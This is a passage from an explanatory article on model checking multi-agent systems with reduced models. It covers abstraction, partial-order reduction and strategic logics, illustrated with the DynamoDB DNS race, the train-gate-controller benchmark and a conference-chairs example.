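# Formal verification of multi-agent systems with reduced models

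## From interacting agents to a model that can be checked

Model checking is a method for proving that a system has a stated property. A program called a model checker takes a mathematical description of the system and works through every state the system can reach. It either confirms the property or returns a counterexample, a run of the system that violates the property. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson, and independently Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis, developed the method in the early 1980s. It is still used most often in hardware design.

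A multi-agent system consists of several components, called agents, that act on their own and affect one another, such as trains and a signal controller, voters and an election authority, or robots in a swarm. Agents need not be intelligent. Faults often lie in the interaction between agents rather than in any one agent, which makes an exhaustive check attractive. But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of agents, and many realistic systems have too many states for any computer to go through. Verifiers therefore check a smaller model and apply the result to the full one. Whether the result holds for the full model depends on how they shrank it and which property they checked.

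### Two agents and four global states

DynamoDB, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) database service, uses two kinds of automated agents to maintain its DNS records, which translate the service's name into network addresses. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?*, a "planner" monitors the servers that distribute traffic and draws up plans for routing it, while an "enactor" writes those plans into the DNS. The region affected by the outage has three enactors, but a first model needs only one planner and one enactor.

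The planner has two local states, *idle* and *ready* (it holds a finished plan). The enactor also has two, *free* and *busy*. Three events can occur. *Compute* takes the planner from idle to ready, and *apply* takes the enactor from busy to free. Both are private, since only one agent takes part in each. *Hand over* is shared. It can occur only when the planner is ready and the enactor is free, and it simultaneously moves the planner to idle and the enactor to busy.

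*Towards Partial Order Reductions for Strategic Ability* (Jamroga, Penczek and colleagues, 2020) gives the general construction. Each agent *i* has a finite set of local states *Lᵢ*, an initial state, a set of events it can take part in, and a rule that specifies which events each local state allows and which local states they lead to. A global state is a tuple (*l₁*, …, *lₙ*) with one local state per agent. An event can occur in a global state if every agent that shares the event is in a local state that allows it. Those agents then move to their next local states, and the others stay where they are. For the planner, which starts idle, and the enactor, which starts free, this construction gives the following model.

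| Global state | Facts that hold | Possible events |
|---|---|---|
| (idle, free) | none | compute → (ready, free) |
| (ready, free) | *ready* | hand over → (idle, busy) |
| (idle, busy) | *busy* | compute → (ready, busy); apply → (idle, free) |
| (ready, busy) | *ready*, *busy* | apply → (ready, free) |

The model is a transition system, which consists of states, steps between them, and labels that record which basic facts hold in each state. A run is an infinite path through the system from the initial state.

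In the state (idle, busy) both agents can act, and the model lets them do so one at a time in either order. Both orders end in (ready, free) but pass through different states. Computer scientists call this interleaving. It needs no global clock, so it suits agents whose actions have no fixed timing relative to one another. It can also be useful when a clock exists. Jamroga and colleagues mention simulated robot football. A single computer with a clock ticking every 0.3 nanoseconds can run a match, but a model with one step per tick would be too large to be useful.

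The recipe can produce a model much larger than the description. With *n* agents of *k* local states each, the description lists *nk* local states, while the model has up to *kⁿ* global states, since some combinations may be unreachable. Ten agents with five local states each have a description of 50 local states and a model of up to 9,765,625 global states. With twenty such agents, the description doubles in size and the bound on global states rises to about 95 trillion. This growth is called state explosion. The description is therefore a succinct representation of the model, but a checker has to reason about the model itself.

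Testing, that is, executing the system many times and watching for faults, can miss states that the system can reach. For example, the events compute, hand over, compute lead to the state (ready, busy), in which a newer plan is waiting while the enactor still works on an older one. But if the enactor is quick in the laboratory, apply always comes before the next compute, and no test run reaches this state. Testers also cannot try every order of events, because two agents that perform ten private events each can do so in 184,756 different orders, and three agents in about 5.5 trillion. A model checker needs to visit each global state only once, because what can happen next depends only on the current state. There are 121 states for two agents (eleven positions for each) and 1,331 for three. Exhaustive exploration therefore takes far less computation than exhaustive testing, though it still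 grows exponentially with the number of agents.

The October 2025 outage of Amazon DynamoDB resulted partly from the order in which events occurred. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes an event that lasted from 11:48 PM on October 19 to 2:20 PM on October 20, Pacific time. InfoQ (2025) reports that the company traced it to "a latent race condition" in the DNS management system. A race condition is a fault that appears only under some orders of events, and a latent one can remain in a working system until one of those orders occurs. The computer scientist Murat Demirbas, in *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025), argues that the race condition was only the trigger and that deeper fragilities in the system amplified it.

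### Languages for stating properties

A model checker needs the property in a formal language, usually a temporal logic, which describes how the labels change along a run. Linear temporal logic (LTL) has four main operators. G *p* means that *p* holds in every state from now on, F *p* that it holds now or at some later point, *p* U *q* that *p* holds until *q* does, and X *p* that *p* holds in the next state. A model satisfies an LTL formula if all its runs do. For example, G(*busy* → F ¬*busy*) means that whenever the enactor is busy, it later becomes free. The four-state model satisfies this formula because, after a hand-over, the planner can compute at most one new plan before the only possible event is apply.

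CTL* adds two quantifiers over runs, A for "on all runs from here" and E for "on some run from here". Nesting them lets us express that something always remains possible. For example, AG EF(¬*ready* ∧ ¬*busy*) means that from every reachable state, some run leads back to the starting point. This formula also holds in the model. Grumberg, in *Abstractions and Reductions in Model Checking*, describes the same pattern as "reaching a reset state" and notes that LTL cannot express it.

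ACTL*, the universal fragment of CTL*, permits only the quantifier A and allows negation only in front of basic facts, because negating "all runs" would express "some run". For example, AG(¬*ready* ∨ AF *busy*) means that whenever a plan is ready, every continuation reaches a state in which the enactor is busy. LTL formulas belong to ACTL*, since each has a single implicit A in front. The corresponding fragment with only E is ECTL*.

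The operator X ("in the next state") is questionable for agents without a common clock. In a clocked circuit it has a clear use, and *Model Checking, Abstractions and Reductions* has an example in which a sum must appear exactly four steps after its inputs. Without a common clock, "the next state" means the state after whichever agent moves next. In (ready, free) the formula X *busy* is true, because *hand over* is the only possible event. If an unrelated third agent with a private event is added, the formula becomes false, although the planner and the enactor have not changed. *Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) drops X for this reason, as does much of the work on asynchronous agents. Little is lost by dropping it, and more reductions become possible, as shown below.

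### What an agent can enforce

Temporal logic describes what happens on runs. It has no means of expressing what an agent can bring about. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL*) therefore adds the formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ, where A is now a group of agents: the group has a joint strategy that makes γ true on every run that can result, whatever the others do. So ⟨⟨i⟩⟩F *win* states that agent *i* can make sure of winning eventually. If the group is empty nobody chooses anything, and the formula reduces to the "all runs" of CTL*. (Other logics add an operator for what an agent knows.)

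A strategy specifies which event an agent picks in each situation, and the truth of the formula depends on what counts as a situation. Jamroga and colleagues use the standard four types of strategy, which combine what an agent can observe with what it can remember. Under perfect information (I), the choice may depend on the whole global state, while under imperfect information (i) it may depend only on the agent's own local state. With perfect recall (R), the choice may also depend on the history so far, while without recall (r) it may depend only on the present.

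To illustrate the difference, suppose the planner has one more private event, *wait*, which leaves it idle. Its goal is to deliver at least one plan without ever having a finished plan ready while the enactor is busy: F *busy* ∧ G ¬(*ready* ∧ *busy*). Under imperfect information and without recall, the planner must do the same thing every time it is idle. If it always waits, it delivers nothing, and if it always computes, the run *compute*, *hand over*, *compute* violates the second half of the goal, so no strategy works. With perfect information, the planner can achieve the goal by computing when the enactor is free and waiting when it is busy. With recall but imperfect information, it can deliver one plan and then always wait.

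Suppose the goal is instead an endless supply of plans, expressed by G F *ready* rather than F *busy*, and that the enactor eventually finishes each plan. Recall no longer helps, because the planner's local history doesn't show when the enactor has finished. Any moment the planner picks for its next computation may therefore be too early.

| Strategy type | One plan, never a clash | Endless plans, never a clash |
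|---|---|---|
| Perfect information, with or without recall (IR, Ir) | can enforce | can enforce |
| Imperfect information with recall (iR) | can enforce | cannot |
| Imperfect information without recall (ir) | cannot | cannot |

Real agents rarely see the whole global state, so imperfect information is usually the realistic assumption. But in a doctoral thesis, Kurpiewski (2025) describes exact checking of strategic ability under imperfect information as intractable for many real applications.

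### When one model can stand in for another

Let *M* be the full model and *M′* a smaller one. *M′* simulates *M* if one can pair states of *M* with states of *M′* under three conditions:

- every initial state of *M* has a partner that is an initial state of *M′*;
- partners have the same labels, at least for the facts the property mentions;
- if *s* and *s′* are partners and *M* has a step from *s* to *t*, then *M′* has a step from *s′* to some partner of *t*.

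The basic rule of the subject is that if all runs of the reduced model *M′* satisfy a property, then all runs of the full model *M* satisfy it too. Any run of *M* can be matched step by step, starting from the partner of its first state, to give a run of *M′* with the same sequence of labels. If the run of *M* violated the property, the matching run of *M′* would violate it too, which contradicts the assumption. The rule does not extend to properties that only *some* run must satisfy. The definition allows *M′* to have extra steps, so *M* may lack the run of *M′* that satisfies the property, and nothing follows about *M*.

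Grumberg states that if *M′* simulates *M*, every ACTL* formula true in *M′* is also true in *M*. Proving this for formulas with nested quantifiers requires matching individual states as well as whole runs, so simulation is defined step by step. In the opposite direction, every ECTL* formula true in *M* is also true in *M′*.

A reduced model that has every behaviour of the full model, and possibly more, is an over-approximation, or may-abstraction. An under-approximation, or must-abstraction, has only behaviours that the full model also has. A "some run" property that holds in an under-approximation also holds in the full model, but an "all runs" property might not. The reverse is true for over-approximations. Deleting states and steps produces an under-approximation, so a verifier who does this to prove an "all runs" property must separately show that every deleted run is equivalent to one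 that remains.

The formula AG(*request* → AF *grant*), meaning that every request leads to a grant, is true in a model where no request ever occurs. Grumberg recommends pairing it with a "sanity check", EF *request*, meaning that a request occurs in some run. But the truth of a "some run" property in an over-approximation is no evidence that it holds in the full model. Verifying both formulas in an over-approximation therefore proves that every request in the full model leads to a grant, but not that any request occurs there.

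Bisimulation removes the asymmetry. Two models are bisimilar if their states can be paired so that paired states have the same labels, each can match every step of the other, and every initial state of either model is paired with an initial state of the other. Bisimilar models satisfy the same CTL* formulas, but this stricter condition allows fewer states to be merged. In *Practical Abstractions for Model Checking Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim, Jamroga and colleagues (2025) observe that such lossless abstractions typically shrink the state space by up to a factor of ten, which leaves models that are still too large in practice. They therefore choose over-approximations, even though only positive results transfer.

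A different compromise keeps the transfer two-way but compares runs more loosely. Two runs are stuttering equivalent if they show the same sequence of labels once immediate repetitions are ignored. For example, *p p q q q* … is equivalent to *p q q* …. Two models are stuttering equivalent if each run of either has an equivalent run in the other. Such models satisfy the same LTL formulas without X, because only formulas with X can depend on the number of repetitions. In the earlier state (idle, busy), if the property mentions only *busy*, the labels are busy, busy, not busy when the planner computes first, and busy, not busy, not busy when the enactor applies first. Without the repetitions, both sequences become "busy, not busy", so a checker could safely explore just one of the two orders. If the property also mentions *ready*, the checker has to keep both orders, because one passes through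 a state where both facts hold and the other through a state where neither does.

### A counterexample that no run produces

A common way to build an over-approximation is to merge states. The verifier chooses a function that maps each full state to a merged one, and the reduced model has a step from one merged state to another whenever *some* full state in the first has a step to *some* full state in the second. Grumberg calls this existential abstraction and shows that the reduced model always simulates the full model.

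Suppose that a verifier wants to prove AG AF *busy*, that the enactor receives work again and again. In the original four-state model, without the wait event, this is true. After (idle, free) only compute can occur, after that only hand over, and the enactor is busy. The property does not mention the planner, so it seems natural to drop the planner's local state. The four states merge into two:

- *Free*, which contains (idle, free) and (ready, free);
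- *Busy*, which contains (idle, busy) and (ready, busy).

Compute leads from (idle, free) to (ready, free), and both lie in Free, so the reduced model has a step from Free to itself. It therefore has a run Free, Free, Free, … on which the enactor never gets any work, and the checker reports a violation. This counterexample is spurious because the full model has no such run. Once the planner has computed a plan, it is ready and cannot compute another until it hands that one over.

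A verifier can check whether the run is real by replaying it in the full model. The replay starts in (idle, free). The only successor in Free is (ready, free), and no step from there stays in Free, so the replay stops after one step. Grumberg calls (ready, free) a dead-end state because the replay reaches it but cannot continue. The reduced model continued by using a step from (idle, free), which she calls a "bad" state because it has the required step but the replay is not there at that point. Merging the two states gave the reduced model a run that neither state supports alone.

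The remedy is to separate (idle, free) and (ready, free) again and leave the rest merged as Busy. In this three-state model, the only step from (idle, free) leads to (ready, free), and the only step from there leads to Busy. Every run therefore visits Busy infinitely often, so AG AF *busy* is true in the three-state model and, by the basic rule, in the full one. G(*busy* → F ¬*busy*) fails in the same model because Busy still has a step to itself. Checking that property would require splitting Busy instead, so how coarse a model can be depends on the property being checked.

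Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000), automated this cycle of checking, replaying and splitting. Their procedure always ends with a proof or a genuine violation for finite systems and properties whose counterexamples are paths or loops. They tried it on a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches (one-bit memory elements) and 10,000 lines of code. The program merged away 144 variables, refined the model three times and found a subtle error. Two existing model checkers could not handle the design.

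### Storing a model compactly

Those two checkers already used a compact representation. They stored sets of states in binary decision diagrams (BDDs), which represent a set of states as a Boolean function of the variables. A BDD can be far smaller than a list of the states. With 100 two-valued variables, the set of all states in which the first variable is false has 2⁹⁹ members, but a BDD with a single decision node represents it. Another technique encodes the question "is there a violating run of at most *m* steps?" as one large logical formula and passes it to a SAT solver, which searches for an assignment of values that makes the formula true.

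Kim and colleagues distinguish BDDs and SAT encodings from model reduction. A BDD or a SAT encoding changes how the computer represents the model but keeps the same states and runs, so a result holds directly for the full model without a proof that it transfers. The computer must still reason about all those states, however, and the BDDs can become too large when the states have no regular structure. Reduction replaces the model with one that has fewer states or steps, so its results apply to the full model only as far as a transfer theorem guarantees. The two approaches combine well, and Clarke and colleagues use BDDs inside their refinement procedure.

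For a reduction to help, the verifier must also be able to build the reduced model without first building the full one. This is central to the method Clarke, Grumberg and Long present in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, which derives the reduced model from the program text. Computing all the merged steps exactly can still take a lot of computation. Grumberg therefore describes a faster approximation that works piece by piece through the formulas describing the program but may add still more steps. Extra steps never invalidate a positive result, but they make spurious counterexamples more likely.

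### Two questions for every verified system

A proof obtained from a reduced model supports a claim about a real system only if the result also holds for the full model and the full model describes the real system well enough for the property in question.

We can prove that a result transfers from the reduced model to the full model by specifying the relation between them and the class of properties it preserves, then showing that the reduction establishes that relation. Mathematics alone cannot settle whether the full model fits the system, because a database service or an election is not a transition system, and somebody had to decide what to leave out. Younas (2025), who reconstructed the DynamoDB race for the model checker Spin, acknowledges that he worked from the published post-mortem and "a few assumptions", without knowing all the internals, and that he had the benefit of hindsight.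 Demirbas then built on that model, using ChatGPT to translate it into the specification language TLA+.

The planner and enactor above show that such choices can determine which failures a model is able to represent. The race that AWS reported was between two enactors, so it cannot occur in a model with only one. Every result about the four-state model is exact, and the transfer from three states to four is proved, but these results don't cover that race.

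## Trains sharing a tunnel and the order of events

In the planner and enactor model, a checker could safely explore just one order of *compute* and *apply* if the property mentioned only *busy*. Partial-order reduction applies this idea throughout a model by exploring only some of the orders in which independent events can occur. A theorem guarantees that every run it skips is equivalent to one it explores. The standard example is the Train-Gate-Controller system, a benchmark since the 1990s that is small enough to reduce by hand.

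### Two trains and eight states

Several trains run on separate circular tracks that all pass through one narrow tunnel. A train is waiting to enter (W), in the tunnel (T) or away (A). A controller operates a light, which is green (G) or red (R). Train *i* has three events:

- *enterᵢ* takes it from W to T;
- *leaveᵢ* takes it from T to A;
- *returnᵢ* takes it from A back to W.

The train shares the first two events with the controller. It can enter only when the light is green. Entering turns the light red, and leaving turns it green again. The event *returnᵢ* is private to the train. At the start, the light is green and every train is waiting. The basic facts are *in₁*, *in₂* and so on, where *inᵢ* means train *i* is in the tunnel.

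With two trains, and with each global state written as (light, train 1, train 2), the construction from the previous section gives this model.

| Global state | Facts that hold | Possible events |
|---|---|---|
| (G, W, W) | none | enter₁ → (R, T, W); enter₂ → (R, W, T) |
| (R, T, W) | *in₁* | leave₁ → (G, A, W) |
| (R, W, T) | *in₂* | leave₂ → (G, W, A) |
| (G, A, W) | none | return₁ → (G, W, W); enter₂ → (R, A, T) |
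| (G, W, A) | none | return₂ → (G, W, W); enter₁ → (R, T, A) |
| (R, A, T) | *in₂* | return₁ → (R, W, T); leave₂ → (G, A, A) |
| (R, T, A) | *in₁* | return₂ → (R, T, W); leave₁ → (G, A, A) |
| (G, A, A) | none | return₁ → (G, W, A); return₂ → (G, A, W) |

Eight of the 18 conceivable combinations are reachable, and none of them has both trains in the tunnel. With *n* trains, there are 2ⁿ reachable states in which the tunnel is empty, because each train is either waiting or away. There are another *n* · 2ⁿ⁻¹ in which one of the *n* trains is in the tunnel and each of the others is waiting or away. The total is (*n* + 2) · 2ⁿ⁻¹, or 6,144 states for ten trains and about 11.5 million for twenty. Nearly all of this growth comes from recording which trains are waiting and which are away, and a property about the tunnel does not involve that distinction.

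### Which events can change places

Two events can change places only if no agent takes part in both. *Return₁* and *enter₂* share no agent, and from (G, A, W) either order leads to (R, W, T). *Enter₁* and *enter₂* cannot change places because the controller takes part in both, and once one train has entered, the other has to wait.

The labels of the states along the way matter too. An event is invisible if it never changes a fact that the property mentions. Jamroga and colleagues call two events independent if they have no agent in common and at least one of them is invisible, and dependent otherwise. For a property about *in₁* and *in₂*, the return events are invisible, while the enter and leave events are visible.

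If one sequence of events turns into another by repeated swaps of neighbouring independent events, the two belong to the same Mazurkiewicz trace. (For infinite sequences, every finite beginning of either one must extend to a rearrangement of some beginning of the other.) The name comes from Antoni Mazurkiewicz, who introduced traces in 1977 and later worked on the strategic version of the method with Jamroga. These two sequences, each repeated forever, belong to one trace:

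- enter₁, leave₁, enter₂, return₁, leave₂, return₂;
- enter₁, leave₁, return₁, enter₂, leave₂, return₂.

In both runs the tunnel is empty, then holds train 1, then is empty, then holds train 2, then is empty again. The runs differ only in how many steps each phase lasts, so they are stuttering equivalent, and no LTL formula without X can distinguish them. A checker verifying such a formula needs only one of them.

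### The search and its three conditions

The algorithm builds the reduced model directly from the descriptions of the agents. It is a depth-first search, which follows one run until it reaches nothing new and then goes back to try the alternatives. For the state *g* at the end of the current run, it

1. determines the set *en*(*g*) of all events possible in *g*;
2. chooses a subset *E*(*g*) of them;
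3. computes the state to which each event in *E*(*g*) leads and continues from there;
4. goes back once it has dealt with every event in *E*(*g*).

If *E*(*g*) always equals *en*(*g*), the search produces the full model. The savings come from the states where it can choose fewer events, and three conditions govern the choice:

- **C1.** On every run of the full model that starts in *g*, an event that depends on some event in *E*(*g*) can occur only after an event from *E*(*g*) has occurred.
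- **C2.** If *E*(*g*) leaves out a possible event, then every event in *E*(*g*) is invisible.
- **C3.** Every cycle in the reduced model contains at least one state where *E*(*g*) = *en*(*g*).

In the initial state (G, W, W), either train can enter first. Choosing *enter₁* alone would violate C1, because *enter₂* depends on *enter₁* and could occur first, and C2, because *enter₁* is visible. The search therefore explores both events. After *enter₁* it reaches (R, T, W), where only *leave₁* can occur, and then (G, A, W).

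In (G, A, W), the possible events are *return₁* and *enter₂*, and the search can explore only *return₁*. Only the events of train 1 depend on *return₁*, and a train that is away can do nothing but return, so C1 holds. C2 holds because *return₁* is invisible. The event leads back to (G, W, W) and closes a cycle, but the search explored every possible event in (G, W, W), so C3 holds. The search skips *enter₂* in this state and, by the same reasoning, *enter₁* in (G, W, A).

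The reduced model has five of the original eight states and six of the original fourteen steps. The states (R, A, T), (R, T, A) and (G, A, A) are gone. With *n* trains, the reduced model has the initial state and two more states per train, one with that train in the tunnel and one with it away.

| Trains | States, full model | States, reduced model | Steps, full model | Steps, reduced model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
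| 2 | 8 | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| 5 | 112 | 11 | 400 | 15 |
| 10 | 6,144 | 21 | 38,400 | 30 |
| 20 | 11,534,336 | 41 | 131,072,000 | 60 |

The train example satisfies C3 so easily that it hardly shows why the condition is needed. Suppose that a lamp beside the track has one private event, *blink*, which changes nothing. In the initial state, choosing *blink* alone satisfies C1 and C2. But *blink* leads back to the initial state, so the search would stop there with a model in which no train ever moves. C3 prevents this by requiring the search to explore every event possible in that state, since it is the only state in the cycle.

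The lamp also shows why C2 is needed. In (R, T, W), the possible events are now *leave₁* and *blink*. Choosing *leave₁* alone satisfies C1, since the red light keeps the other train out, and does not violate C3. But the full model has a run in which the lamp blinks forever and train 1 stays in the tunnel. A search that ignored C2 would miss this run and wrongly confirm G(*in₁* → F ¬*in₁*), the property that train 1 always leaves the tunnel after entering it.

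A verifier may reasonably consider that run unrealistic, since nothing prevents the train from leaving. The concurrency-fairness assumption excludes it, along with every other run on which some event remains possible forever while only other agents' events occur. Under this assumption, C1 and C3 are enough without C2.

C1 is the hardest of the three to check because it refers to runs of the full model, which the search is meant to avoid building. Lomuscio, Penczek and Qu (2010) used a simple local test in *Partial order reductions for model checking temporal-epistemic logics over interleaved multi-agent systems*. Their program looks for a single invisible event that shares no agent with any other currently possible event. If it finds one, it explores only that event. Otherwise, it explores all the currently possible events. The test does not consider events that may become possible later,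 but this makes no difference for the trains, because a train that is away has only one possible event.

### The price of dropping X

In the five-state model, a train that has left the tunnel always returns to the waiting point before anything else happens, so the formula G(*in₁* → X X ¬*in₂*) is true. The formula states that train 2 is never in the tunnel two steps after train 1 is. It is false in the eight-state model, where train 2 can enter immediately after train 1 leaves. Formulas with X can count steps, and the reduction changes the number of steps, so these formulas must be excluded. Their exclusion matters little when the agents have no common clock.

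Lomuscio and colleagues found that the reduction preserves CTL* without X, as well as LTL, if the search explores exactly one event whenever it leaves others out. The search already does this on the trains, so their program produced the same reduction for CTL* as for LTL. Their separate version for ACTL* achieved no reduction on the trains, which they attribute to loops of invisible events. The results can differ in this way because the two versions rest on different sufficient conditions. Since ACTL* is a part of CTL*, a verifier can also use the CTL* version for an ACTL* formula.

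### Why the reduction also preserves strategies

The properties so far concern what happens on all runs. Checking what the controller can enforce is different, because a reduction that removes steps might also remove some of the choices open to the controller or its opponents. ATL* can distinguish more models than LTL can, which normally means that the reduced model must keep more. However, the central result of Jamroga and colleagues is that the reduction made for LTL without X works almost unchanged for a large part of ATL*.

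The theorem by Jamroga and colleagues covers formulas ⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ in which γ is an LTL formula without X, and combinations of such formulas with "not" and "and". It assumes that agents choose actions by their current local state alone, with no recall of earlier states. Each of these formulas is true in the reduced model exactly when it is true in the full model. In the train system, for example, ⟨⟨c⟩⟩G ¬*in₁* states that the controller *c* can keep train 1 out of the tunnel forever. It is true in both models, because the controller can choose to admit only train 2. The theorem does not cover formulas with one strategic operator inside another, as in "the controller can reach a state from which train 1 can stay out forever". Jamroga and colleagues consider such nested properties of little practical interest, but they give no survey of specifications to support this.

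The only adjustment is that every event involving a member of A counts as visible, even if it changes no fact in the formula. This makes no difference for the controller, because its events are entering and leaving, which are already visible.

One half of the proof is easy. The reduced model contains only runs of the full model, so a strategy that succeeds on all runs of the full model also succeeds on those that remain. (The definition also requires that the strategy allow at least one infinite run, and the argument for the other half supplies one.)

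For the other half, suppose that a strategy of A achieves γ in the reduced model. We have to show that every run π of the full model that the strategy allows satisfies γ.

1. Conditions C1 to C3 guarantee that the reduced model contains a run π′ that is stuttering equivalent to π and has the same visible events in the same order.
2. All events of A are visible, so each member of A takes part in the same events in the same order on π and π′.
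3. An agent's local state changes only through its own events, and each event leads from a given local state to exactly one other. Each member of A therefore starts in the same local state on both runs, and after each of its events it is again in the same local state on both.
4. A strategy under imperfect information depends only on the local state. Since it allows the events of A on π, it also allows them on π′.
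5. The run π′ therefore belongs to the reduced model and follows the strategy, so it satisfies γ. Since γ contains no X and π is stuttering equivalent to π′, π satisfies γ too.

The argument depends mainly on the third and fourth steps. An agent that sees only its local state cannot react to the order of other agents' events. In both train runs listed earlier, the controller sees green, red, green, red, green, so when train 2 enters, the controller's decision cannot depend on whether train 1 has already returned. Memory would not help, because the controller would remember the same lights in both runs. Accordingly, Gurov, Jamroga and colleagues (2024) show that the same reduction scheme works for agents with memory.

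The third step requires asynchronous agents. If all agents moved together at every step, an agent's next local state could depend on what the others chose at the same time. Two runs could then contain the same events for an agent but take it through different local states.

Treating the coalition's events as visible can make the reduced model larger. To verify what train 1 can enforce, the search must treat *return₁* as visible. Both possible events in (G, A, W) are then visible, so the search must explore both, and seven of the eight states remain. For a coalition of both trains, every event is visible and there is no reduction. Under concurrency-fairness, the coalition's events don't need to be made visible, because a Mazurkiewicz trace already fixes the order of each agent's own events, and the five-state model works for every coalition.

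### Agents that see the whole system

An agent with perfect information can react to the order of others' events, and the proof breaks down. Jamroga and colleagues demonstrate this with two agents. Agent 1 can perform a private event *a* once, agent 2 can perform a private event *b* once, and when agent 2 has finished, the two can idle together. Consider the following joint strategy:

- agent 1 performs *a* if *b* has not yet occurred, and otherwise idles;
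- agent 2 performs *b* whether or not *a* has occurred.

This strategy allows the run *a*, *b*, *idle*, *idle*, … but not the run *b*, *a*, *idle*, *idle*, …, because agent 1 no longer performs *a* after *b*. The events *a* and *b* have no agent in common, so they are independent as long as the property mentions neither. The two runs therefore belong to the same trace, and a reduction that keeps just one run per trace could keep the one the strategy forbids. Under imperfect information, a strategy cannot allow one of these runs and forbid the other, because agent 1 does not see whether *b* has occurred and so, in its initial local state, performs *a* either in both cases or in neither.

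The example refutes a step of the proof but does not provide a formula that is true in one model and false in the other. For that, Jamroga and colleagues use the trains and the formula ⟨⟨c⟩⟩(F *in₁* ∧ F *in₂*), which means that the controller can let each train into the tunnel at some point. They state that under perfect information this formula holds in the full model and fails in the reduced one, but they give no derivation.

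A controller without recall must take the same action every time the system is in (G, W, W). Suppose it admits train 1. In the full model, it can admit train 2 in the state (G, A, W), where train 1 is away and so has had its turn. In the reduced model, *enter₂* is not available in that state, so train 1 returns, the system is back in (G, W, W), and the controller has to admit train 1 again.

By the article's definitions, however, the formula seems to fail in the full model too. The controller cannot stop train 1 from returning before train 2 enters. If that happens every time, the run is *enter₁*, *leave₁*, *return₁*, repeated forever. This run follows the controller's strategy and belongs to both models, but train 2 never enters. If the controller admits train 2 first, the same problem arises with the trains swapped. Concurrency-fairness does not exclude this run, because *enter₂* becomes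 impossible each time train 1 is in the tunnel. The example would work under a stronger fairness assumption, that every event that the strategy allows and that is possible again and again must eventually occur. Train 2 would then enter in the full model but still not in the reduced one.

The two-agent example is therefore stronger evidence than the train formula. It shows that the proof does not extend to perfect information, while the train formula leaves open whether a formula's truth value can change under the article's definitions. *Strategic Abilities of Asynchronous Agents* (Jamroga, Penczek and Sidoruk, 2020) proposes a repair for other counterintuitive effects of those definitions. Almost all earlier results had suggested that perfect information makes strategic ability easier to verify, but here it is for the agents with less information that a verifier can safely use the smaller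 model.

### How much smaller the models become

The reduction is the one already developed for LTL, so a verifier can use existing software. Jamroga and colleagues described three systems in Spin's input language, applied Spin's built-in reduction, and compared the sizes of the full and reduced models. They did not measure how much faster a checker decides the strategic formulas on the reduced models.

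For the trains, the property was that the controller can keep any two of them from being in the tunnel at the same time. With *n* trains, the reported size is O(2ⁿ⁺¹) for the full model and O(*n*) for the reduced one, so growth drops from exponential to linear, and the measurements for three to ten trains are consistent with this. The estimate for the full model omits a slowly growing factor of (*n* + 2)/4, since the exact count is (*n* + 2) · 2ⁿ⁻¹ states. Lomuscio and colleagues include such a factor in their formula for the full model.

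Lomuscio and colleagues report that the reduced model has 3 + 4(*n* − 1) states for up to ten trains, so it has seven states for two trains rather than five. Their property also concerned what train 1 knows, so *return₁* had to count as visible, as it does when train 1 belongs to the coalition. They report the same reduction when the property omits the knowledge part, although the conditions would then allow five states. Their algorithm is not guaranteed to produce the smallest possible model.

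The second system is a pipeline in which each process hands its output to the next. The property to be checked was that no process starts before all the earlier ones have delivered. The reduction removed more than 90% of the model in larger instances, and it removed more as the processes became longer and more numerous. A process works alone between receiving its input and handing on its output, and the longer it does so, the more interchangeable orders of events there are.

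In the third system, Asynchronous Simple Voting, voters choose among candidates and a coercer demands proof of how they voted. The property was that a voter can vote for one candidate and show the coercer a receipt for another. With seven voters and one coercer, the reduction removed 62% of the states and up to 70% of the transitions. Removing 62% of the states makes the model 2.6 times smaller, which is a small saving compared with exponential growth. If each additional voter triples the number of states, the same percentage reduction with eight voters would leave slightly more states than the full model has with seven. The percentage rises with the number of voters, though. The known practical algorithms for strategic ability under imperfect information also take time exponential in the size of the model, so even a moderate reduction can shorten the check considerably.

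The differences between the three systems come from how much their agents do without one another. Suppose that *n* agents each perform *k* private, invisible events and then stop. The full model has (*k* + 1)ⁿ states, because every combination of positions can occur. The reduced model needs only *nk* + 1, because it can run the agents one after another. At the other extreme, if all agents take part in every event, no two events are independent, so none can be reordered. The trains are close to the first case because they interact only with the controller, and their private returns account for most of the states. The voting system is further from it because the coercer interacts with every voter and the property makes votes and receipts visible.

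Lomuscio and colleagues also tried a protocol that keeps copies of the same data consistent across several processor caches, so each cache must respond to what the others do. For six caches, the reduction shrank the model from 4,451,778 states to 1,311,698, a factor of 3.4. For seven, they report only a reduced model, with 12,585,834 states, so the reduction let them handle one more cache.

The property and the coalition determine which events are visible, so the reduction depends on them as well as on the system. The user therefore specifies both before the tool that Kurpiewski, Pazderski and colleagues (2021) present in *STV+Reductions* reduces a model. The tool then displays the reduced model highlighted inside the full one, and its examples include the two-train system. It stores every state individually, and its developers wrote that for voting procedures, state explosion still "prevents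 verification of anything but toy models".

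## Flaws found in proved reductions and verified systems

Jamroga and colleagues proved that a strategic formula has the same truth value in the reduced model as in the full one. This does not help if the formula means something other than its author intended, and they later found such a case in their own framework. Other researchers found errors in the proofs behind partial-order reduction, and bugs in systems whose central code had a correct proof.

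### A conference that two chairs cannot stop

*Strategic Abilities of Asynchronous Agents* describes a conference planned during an epidemic. The Steering Chair can *give up* the conference or *proceed*. *Proceed* is shared with the General Chair and opens the conference. The General Chair and the Organizing Chair then hold it *on site* or *online*. They share both events, so each can occur only if both chairs choose it.

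At the start, the General Chair can only *proceed*, and the Organizing Chair has no say in whether the conference opens. If the Steering Chair wants it to open, it opens. The formula ⟨⟨gc, oc⟩⟩G ¬*open*, meaning that the General Chair and the Organizing Chair can keep the conference from ever opening, should therefore be false.

Under the original definitions it is true. Suppose the General Chair chooses *proceed* and then *on site*, while the Organizing Chair chooses *online*. What happens depends on the Steering Chair:

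- If the Steering Chair gives up, the conference never opens, and the run continues forever without further change.
- If the Steering Chair proceeds, the conference opens. The other two chairs have then made choices that do not match, no event can occur, and the run ends.

The definitions considered only infinite runs, so they ignored the second run, which gets stuck. The conference never opens in the first run, which is the only one left. The strategy therefore counts as successful, even though it fails in the second run. The definitions also required a strategy to allow at least one infinite run, but this strategy meets that requirement because the first run is infinite.

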